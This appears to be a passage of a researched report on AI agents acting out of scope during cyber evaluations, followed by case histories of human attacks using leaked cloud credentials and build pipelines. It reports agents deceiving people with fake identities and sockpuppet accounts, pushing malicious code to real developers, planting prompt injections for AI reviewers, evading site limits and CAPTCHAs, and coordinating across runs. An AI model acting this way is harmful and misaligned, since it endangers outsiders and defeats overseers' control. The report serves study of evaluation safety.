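To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic cut each transcript at an important moment, changed something in it and let the same model continue from there. Another model graded what happened next. In the longer reruns, a Claude model simulated the computer systems' replies to the agent's commands. If an agent had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

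| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the package plan | It said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (around 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it |
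| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% of reruns without the change |
| Internal research model | Permission to quit, without penalty, if the environment had failed | It always quit within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the domain belonged to an established business | It still acted against the site in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
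| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | It acted in about 23% of reruns, and in nearly all of those it only read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted |

The three models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but it mostly held back when told it lacked permission. The research model responded to evidence that its target was real. Mythos 5 is the most troubling case because it could state that the target was probably real and attack it anyway, and only a blunt statement reliably deterred it.

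Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original agent's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. The original agent had clearly said this about only 1% of them, and had described 72% as part of the simulation. The model could evidently recognise a real system when doing so did not threaten a plan it was carrying out.

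Being in the middle of a task seems to have made the models much less likely to stop. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. The other two models showed the same pattern.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 was being dishonest. When asked mid-run whether its actions could do real harm, it admitted the possibility 27% of the time if told its answer was a private note the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These sometimes produced descriptions of a real network while the model was writing about a fake one. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results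 as only weak evidence.

The reruns have other weaknesses. They begin partway through a long transcript, so the model may just be continuing what it was already doing. The added evidence and made-up replies are imperfect copies of the real environment. Each model's results also come from a single original run. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than the absolute percentages, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both versions.

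### How often would it happen again?

Anthropic then built new tests that started from scratch. An AI model acting as an auditor set up a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet that could not be solved within the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

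Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than Mythos 5, so Anthropic presents this as an improvement. But two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21% and 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12%. Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady decline in scores. Anthropic doubts that the test can rank its models precisely.

The percentages are also poor guides to what would happen in an ordinary evaluation. The auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up, and nobody knows how often agents meet an impossible task with unclear limits in normal use. A deeper problem is that the tests can't show whether the two newer models would mistake the real internet for a simulation. Both did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

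Replaying the original incidents avoids part of that problem, because the transcripts contain evidence from real systems. Given the transcripts up to just before the harmful actions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 generally held back more often than the original models. The one clear exception was the research model's transcript, where Opus 5 almost always went on to attack the neighbouring machines.

Two more simulations tested whether the problem was confined to hacking tasks and to Irregular's set-up. In ordinary programming and data tasks that no agent could finish from inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model on these tasks, although its chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. Eight production models were tested in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them attacked.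 Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means to score well by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. That version attacked in 38% of runs.

These results all come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, and METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to more transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

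Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour in its training, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out tasks that the model could not legitimately finish, where it would have been rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and one without. It chose the version without them because it suspected that such tasks made models lazy and its employees found that version much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

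## What happened when agents were given internet access on purpose?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing targeted real people and organisations over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them. Mythos 5 also caused most of the trouble in this incident. The agents never broke out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and AISI and Anthropic each published a longer study of it on 23 October.

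### 122 runs on an open network

AISI tested seven models in 122 total runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. AISI gave the agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, but it did not tell them to use it only for that. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models were not told to avoid the internet.

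AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rates below are calculated from AISI's counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Derived rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | About 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates are rough because some runs had faulty instructions, and the runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts that agents in earlier runs had left behind. The 19 actions also differ a lot in seriousness, and most of them were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

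### The attempt to get malicious code into a real project

That agent first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and searched there for related projects. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that coincidental matches led the agent to two real developers who had nothing to do with the test.

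The agent opened a GitHub account, using the Tor anonymity network to get past the sign-up checks. It proposed what looked like an ordinary bug fix to one project, but the change contained hidden malicious code. The agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change.

Another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, and the agent denied it. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting support from the second account, so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. It later replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have corrected a mistake.

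A human maintainer refused to accept the change. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours, and the agent kept trying until it reached its token limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The agent's code did run once, when a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, giving the agent brief access to that environment. Someone less careful might have opened it on their own computer.

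### The other behaviours, and what stopped them

The same agent emailed both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had sent. No technical barrier blocked these messages. They failed because the recipients did not run what the agent sent.

The agent also hid instructions where it expected AI coding assistants to read them, a technique called prompt injection. It left a fake automated message saying that its change had been approved and was waiting to be merged. AISI counts these attempts as unsuccessful too, but does not name a defence that stopped them in its public summary.

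The last group of behaviours partly worked. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents on the same test could find them, and later added instructions for working together. Agents in later runs found the accounts and used them. This ended when AISI shut down the evaluation and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left.

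OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared package proxy, which OpenAI could at least take offline. AISI's agents needed only a public website they could all reach. Isolating sandboxes from one another does little to stop agents from communicating if they can all post on the same site.

In GPT-5.6 Sol's run, by contrast, the agent aimed its attack at its proper target, a machine inside the range, but misused outside services to reach it. iTnews reports that the agent registered accounts with six providers of internet naming and tunnelling services, got past four tests meant to keep out automated users, and used the accounts to make an attack server available on the public internet. The attack failed because, the way the agent had set it up, no real system would ever have contacted the server. In four runs, Mythos 5 also exposed attack tools through public tunnelling services.

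Anthropic reviewed the eight other Mythos 5 runs with out-of-scope actions. According to XenoSpectrum, it found a fake payment confirmation page for spreading malware, malware uploaded to a file-sharing service, and an attempt to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. In five of the eight runs, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to influence the reviewer. Nobody has confirmed that any of this compromised a real system.

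In six of the eight runs, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This seems to conflict with AISI's statement that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. Perhaps that statement does not cover the machine AISI gave the agent to work on.

AISI terminated every run within an hour of an alert about traffic leaving through Tor. By then the agents had been taking these actions for up to three days. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

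### AISI's explanation

AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete their task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. When the obvious routes failed, they kept looking for others, as the prompt encouraged them to do. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes an instruction not to give up "if your first approach doesn't work".

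Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. According to the same comment, the harder range sometimes came with instructions written for the other one. These barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed them had no legitimate way to finish. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions.

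The faulty instructions only partly explain the out-of-scope actions, because in some runs agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the agent tried to attack the forbidden network despite a written rule against it. These are not the same ten runs as those with out-of-scope actions on the internet. The forbidden network was part of the exercise, so no outsider was at risk.

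AISI also writes that, at least to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

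AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. Willison was surprised only that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Without sandboxing and with the classifiers off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. The set-up did allow the attacks, but five of the seven models took no out-of-scope action in 44 runs, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal.

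AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter rules on internet access, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the agent wrote at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise.

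Like Anthropic, AISI tested whether correcting the agent's mistake would stop the attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced the study, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The method relies on compaction, which happens during long runs. A model can read only so much text at once, so when the record of a run gets too long, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Mythos 5's summary called the real people it was targeting "personas". A false belief can survive in a summary like this after the evidence against it has been left out.

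The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of Mythos 5's commands.

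Adding all 16 clarifications made no visible difference to what Mythos 5 did. It continued the attack in all 25 replays, but the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so it did not necessarily complete an attack each time.

The clarifications made a large difference to what Mythos 5 said when the researchers stopped the replay and asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. As in Anthropic's tests, the model could judge the situation correctly when asked but did not act on that judgement during the task.

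The researchers then added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An explicit ban worked far better than information about the target, and a ban from the operator had likewise stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns. Evaluators would normally put such a ban in the prompt, where the model might follow it more reliably than in a summary it believes it wrote itself. Even so, a 12% failure rate is too high for a ban to be outsiders' only protection.

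### Mythos 5's bad reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and collected the bad arguments in its answers. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the maintainer must be a planted AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Some arguments were circular. They assumed that the exercise had to be solvable and that attacking the maintainer was the only way left to solve it, and concluded that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 took the date, 2026, as a sign that everything was staged, as it had in Anthropic's package incident.

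The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

One-sided errors could have a more innocent cause. Most hacking exercises are simulated, so a model that has seen many of them may start out expecting every target to be fake. That could explain many of the bad arguments, but not the replays in which Mythos 5 attacked even though it said, when asked, that a real person would suffer.

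Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight at most for the others.

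Many of the attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. When models did hold back, they usually did not undo what the original agent had already done to the maintainer.

### A hundred new scenarios

The replays all start from one unusual run, so AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether the behaviour was more general. Each exercise had a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. AISI counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and examined the reasons models gave for not doing so.

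| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
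| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The third column matters as much as the second. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to make the attack work. A more capable model with the same attitude might carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

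Opus 4.8's score may understate how often it would attack, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's score may not reflect how it would act on a real network, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The scenarios also begin after repeated failure, when a model is most likely to look elsewhere, so Mythos 5's 60% doesn't estimate how often it would attack outsiders in an ordinary test. In the July runs, it went out of scope in some way about a fifth of the time.

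Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to its newer models' low scores, but nobody knows by how much. AISI is less sure, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched may not behave well in a routine capability test, which is where the July incident happened.

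A model's belief that it is in a simulation causes the opposite problem by giving the model an excuse to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are fake. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 also said that real people were fake. OpenAI has also found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, models reasoned that they were in a simulation when the work was real.

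### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). That is much harsher than Anthropic's July view of its own incidents.

Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It thought this agent had strayed somewhat less from its task, because the agent had tried permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum adds that recognising the harm early made agents less likely to attack, but they almost never stopped once they had begun. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in its earlier reruns.

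AISI built the environment and Anthropic trained the model, so each had some interest in where the blame fell, and they shared findings while they worked. Their agreement that Mythos 5 behaved badly is more credible than if either had blamed only the other, but it is not an outside check. Opus 5, one of the models being compared, also ran AISI's simulations and classified the results, which is another weakness. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

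### Real websites and the Medicare portal

AISI's incident happened during a hacking test, but agents allowed to use the web have also caused trouble on less adversarial tasks. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during both evaluations and Anthropic's internal use. Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions.

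In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and got around it instead of stopping. Anthropic had given it access to the live web, but that access didn't entitle it to ignore limits set by website owners. A rule that only allows or blocks whole sites can't enforce this distinction, because an agent that can read a page on an allowed site can also submit a form with false information there.

An agent with internet access can cause trouble with little hacking skill. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident.

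Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This goes further than AISI, which still allows internet access when staff justify it case by case. The suspension applies only to evaluations, so it would not prevent the cases that arose in ordinary internal use.

An OpenAI agent caused a more serious breach in June, when it got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These facts do not establish whether the agent was under evaluation, in training or doing ordinary work for OpenAI, or what access OpenAI had authorised, so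 they are not enough to count the breach as a failure of evaluation containment.

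## How have human intruders exploited leaked cloud credentials?

Human intruders abused other people's cloud credentials for years before AI agents did. In 2019 an intruder took temporary credentials from servers that Capital One and other organisations rented from AWS. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to copy Snowflake customers' databases, and from November 2025 others used stolen AWS keys to mine cryptocurrency. Investigators traced all three cases to the customers' credentials and settings, not to flaws in the cloud providers' software.

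### Capital One, 2019

Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, scanned millions of AWS addresses for servers that customers had misconfigured. According to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling on her sentence, she collected credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them.

The best-known victim was Capital One, an American bank. The FBI's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes a misconfigured firewall that let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers. The intruder, Thompson, used it to get the credentials of a role. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out that these credentials were short-lived, but anyone who could still get through the firewall could request new ones. Thompson used the role on 22 March 2019 and again on 21 April.

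The role could list more than 700 storage folders and copy the contents of some of them. Its name suggests it belonged to the firewall, which has no obvious need to read credit card applications. Thompson copied personal information about 98 million Americans, including roughly 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The Associated Press's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) gives a total of 106 million people.

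Capital One did not notice the theft for almost four months. Thompson had boasted about it in messages to Kat Valentine, a security professional, who reported it, and the bank received an emailed tip on 17 July. The bank's own logs had contained a warning sign since 22 March, when the role was used to list storage folders. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not do this in the ordinary course of business. The OCC, the US bank regulator that fined Capital One $80 million, found that the bank had not set up adequate network controls, data loss protection or alert handling. Capital One neither admitted nor denied this.

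A role without permission to read the card applications would have limited the damage most. A prompt alert would have helped less, because Thompson listed the folders and copied the data on the same day. It could still have shortened the bank's exposure by months, and perhaps led to earlier warnings for Thompson's other victims.

### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. Starting on 14 April 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' accounts. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced every case it handled to customers' credentials. Malware had stolen them from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. Some had been stolen as far back as November 2020, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a few passwords had probably gone unchanged for more than three years.

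The accounts did not require a second factor, so anyone with a user's name and password could download whatever that user could read. The group took the data, demanded money from the victims and advertised the data for sale. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates the direct losses and the criminals' gains at more than $2 million.

Mandiant's Charles Carmakal, quoted by Computer Weekly, said the group had got into more than 100 customers' accounts. Candid.Technology reports about 165 organisations, but these were warned because they might have been exposed. Carmakal's figure is therefore the better guide to how many the group entered.

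Outside researchers received intelligence about the campaign on 22 May, more than five weeks after it began, and contacted Snowflake. Snowflake says it learned of the activity on 23 May, and it told the public a week later. Mandiant blamed the customers' security, but its finding is not fully independent because it was helping Snowflake investigate. CrowdStrike, another security company working for Snowflake, reached the same conclusion.

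CyberInsider lists three missing protections: a second factor, regular password changes, and limits on which networks could connect. The second factor would have helped most, because it works even when the stolen password is still valid. Changing the password helps only if the malware has been removed first. Mandiant wrote that the campaign did not depend on any especially novel or sophisticated technique, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

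### The AWS mining campaign, 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes intruders who mined cryptocurrency in customers' accounts, beginning on 2 November 2025. Miners receive coins in return for running large amounts of computation. The intruders had working keys with permissions close to an administrator's. AWS does not explain how the keys leaked.

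The miners were running within ten minutes of the intruders' first access. The intruders checked the accounts' quotas, which cap how many machines a customer can run, and tested whether their keys could start machines. They then set up 14 groups of machines, each able to grow from 20 machines to 999, for a total of nearly 14,000 if the quotas had allowed it. Some groups used machines with the specialised chips that also run AI models. After using up the quota for groups, the intruders started individual machines until no quota was left.

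The intruders also made themselves hard to remove. They turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so owners had to turn it off before deleting them. They also created a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing. This user had its own key, so revoking only the original key would not have locked the intruders out.

AWS noticed the campaign when its monitoring service, GuardDuty, flagged similar activity in several customers' accounts. AWS sells GuardDuty, and its article partly advertises it. The company has not said how many customers were affected, what they were charged or when the campaign ended. The Hacker News (2025) still described the campaign as ongoing in December. The miners' software was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but one victim could account for many of those downloads.

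AWS recommends temporary credentials, a second authentication factor and narrower permissions. Narrower permissions would have made the biggest difference, because the intruders could not have used the keys to start machines and mine cryptocurrency on them. Temporary credentials would have helped if they had expired before the intruders got them, but would have done little against someone who had a valid credential and needed only ten minutes.

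### How many working credentials are exposed?

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets (credentials) in public code on GitHub during 2025, up 34% on the year before. GitGuardian scans public code changes for strings that match known formats, and uses machine learning to find passwords and other credentials with no fixed format. It counts many secrets without checking that they work.

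In January 2026 the company retested leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A year earlier the figure had been nearly 70%, so owners are revoking them very slowly. The 64% can't be applied to all 28.65 million, because the retest covered only credentials already confirmed as working.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials and gains from making the problem look large, but university researchers with a stricter method also found that exposed credentials last a long time. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about ten million websites as a browser would load them. Their software flagged some two million possible credentials for 14 services. They tested each one with a harmless request to the service and found only 1,748 valid credentials, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI.

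The gap between two million and 1,748 is a good reason to distrust counts based on patterns alone. Most of the false matches came from GitHub's token format, which resembles many ordinary identifiers on the web. But 1,748 is a minimum, because the researchers checked only 14 services and one page per site.

The working credentials had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. One gave full control of several AWS services belonging to a bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Most of the credentials in the sites' JavaScript were in files that build tools had assembled for publication, so a company that scans only its source code could miss them.

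Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of credentials still visible on the sites fell from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only from 1,175 to 865. After about six months, 660 still worked. Many owners had taken the credential off the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. Owners of AWS keys did better than most, revoking 55% of them within two weeks.

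GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of its customers' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An intruder who gets into a company's private code therefore has a good chance of finding more credentials there.

### How soon does someone try them?

Researchers measure how intruders exploit leaked cloud credentials by planting decoy keys and recording every use. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes the most recent test, in which the company put 75 AWS keys in private GitHub repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. Codatus is about to sell a service that warns customers when a repository becomes public. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran an earlier test on GitHub, and the SANS Internet Storm Center, part of a security training company, ran one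 on GitHub and other sites.

Two further tests show that where a key is leaked matters a lot. In *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, ramimac leaked keys on GitLab, a less popular code-hosting site. Dark Reading's *Hunting Cybercriminals with AWS Honey Tokens* covers Project Spacecrab, an older experiment on GitHub and Pastebin, a text-sharing site.

| Test | Where the keys were | First outside use | What AWS did |
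|---|---|---|---|
| Codatus | GitHub | 6 minutes at the earliest, usually about 8 | Restricted the keys after 4.5 to 9 hours |
| Unit 42 | GitHub | Within 5 minutes | Restricted the keys, but the researchers lifted the restriction |
| SANS Internet Storm Center | GitHub | Within minutes | Not reported |
| ramimac | GitLab, with its leak detection on | None seen | Restricted the key after 22 seconds |
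| Project Spacecrab | GitHub | About 30 minutes on average; 83% of keys used | Opened support cases |
| Project Spacecrab | Pastebin | 9% of keys used | Not reported |

Outsiders usually try a key within minutes of its appearing on GitHub, but often they are not thieves. Outsiders used Codatus' keys 139 times, and 126 of those came from a single operation that only checked whether the keys were live. Another eight came from a scanner that did the same. The other five requests, all from one machine, listed what was in the account, and nobody started a server. In the SANS test, nearly all of the attempts came from one company.

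Someone may be running these checks to collect live keys to use or sell later. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after Codatus had made the repository private again.

AWS scans public code for its customers' keys and restricts the ones it finds. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* calls this a "limited quarantine" and adds an automatic response. The quarantine removes dangerous permissions, so it can prevent cryptocurrency mining if it is applied in time. A delay of several hours is too long, because miners can be running ten minutes after an intruder gets in. Scanning public code also doesn't help with credentials that leaked in other ways, such as the passwords that malware stole from Snowflake's customers.

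The decoys therefore give a good idea of how fast people find keys on GitHub, but not of how much damage those people do. Unit 42 provides better evidence of damage because it removed the quarantine to watch what an intruder would do. The intruder started large machines and mined cryptocurrency on them.

### Computing power at someone else's expense

Mining cryptocurrency on rented cloud machines is rarely profitable for anyone who pays for them. In a case that the U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted, Charles Parks defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency. He is not described as having used stolen keys, but the sums show why miners want them, because with stolen keys the victim pays for the computing and the thief keeps the proceeds.

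Thompson also mined cryptocurrency, using stolen credentials to start new servers in her victims' accounts. She kept the proceeds, and the victims were billed for the servers. The Ninth Circuit put the total damage from her crimes at $40 million or more, without separating the mining from the data theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the mining ran from 10 March 2019 or earlier until at least 5 August, a week after the FBI filed its complaint against her. Mining software can keep running unattended, so arresting the intruder doesn't necessarily stop it from adding to the victims' bills.

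A mining operation can also outlast any one credential. Dark Reading's *'Elektra-Leak' Attackers Harvest AWS Cloud Keys in GitHub Campaign* reports that the operation Unit 42 watched created at least 474 large machines in just over five weeks. Unit 42 believes the operation had been active for at least two years. AWS restricted exposed keys throughout the study, but the miners could keep looking for new ones.

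These intruders requested machines in the normal way with valid credentials, so they didn't have to break into the cloud provider to get computing power. In the 2025 campaign, the quota was the only limit the intruders are known to have reached. It capped the number of machines, but the miners could keep running until somebody shut them down. A bill is a weaker limit because it arrives after the money has been spent. But it may have been the clearest warning for Thompson's victims, because she had deleted the signs of mining from their logs. Revoking a credential stops new requests made with it, but the owner still has to find and delete the machines already running.

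Keys for AI services let an intruder run a model directly on the owner's account, without needing cloud machines. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Demir and colleagues found OpenAI keys exposed on websites and warned of the leaks. Within two weeks of the warning, owners removed 71% of the keys from public view, but often without revoking them. Anyone who copied such a key may still be able to use the model until the owner revokes the key or a spending limit cuts it off.

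## How have attacks on build pipelines spread credentials?

Breaking into a build pipeline can lead to many more victims than stealing a company's cloud key, which usually gives access only to that company's account. A pipeline often holds credentials for publishing software and for the cloud accounts the software runs in. It also runs code its owner did not write, such as ready-made components that check for errors, and that code can often read the credentials. An intruder who uses them to publish an altered version of the software can run code wherever people install it, including in other pipelines that hold their own credentials.

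In 2021, intruders altered a script that the code-testing company Codecov supplied for its customers' pipelines, and used it to collect credentials for about two months. More recent attackers have used stolen credentials to compromise further projects. GitHub owns npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. Its *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes campaigns that spread through compromised credentials and malicious scripts in packages.

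### tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines, lets users add components called actions that other people have written. On 14 March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change affects, so that it printed each pipeline's credentials in its logs. Anyone could read the logs of public projects.

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, traces the attack back to SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java programs. In November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer was having trouble with a pipeline and gave it their personal access token, which let it act on GitHub as the maintainer. On 6 December, an attacker proposed a change to the project. The pipeline ran outsiders' changes with access to its credentials, which let the attacker take the token.

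The attacker used the first token three months later, on 11 March, to get into SpotBugs' main repository and steal the credentials stored there, including a token belonging to someone who also maintained Reviewdog, a set of code-review tools. The attacker used this second token to alter a Reviewdog action. The tj-actions project used that action indirectly, so its pipeline ran the altered code and leaked a third token, this one with write access to tj-actions itself.

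The attacker's first known target was the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On 14 March, the attacker obtained a token that allowed changes to one of Coinbase's open-source projects. A maintainer removed the vulnerable workflow 90 minutes later, according to SecurityWeek's *Compromised SpotBugs Token Led to GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack* (2025). Coinbase told the investigators that the attack had caused no damage. The attacker then targeted everyone else who used tj-actions.

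StepSecurity, which sells pipeline monitoring, noticed the wider attack when its software flagged a connection to an unexpected address. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) puts the start of the attack at about 16:00 UTC and StepSecurity's confirmation at 17:00. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 the next day and restored a clean copy eight hours later.

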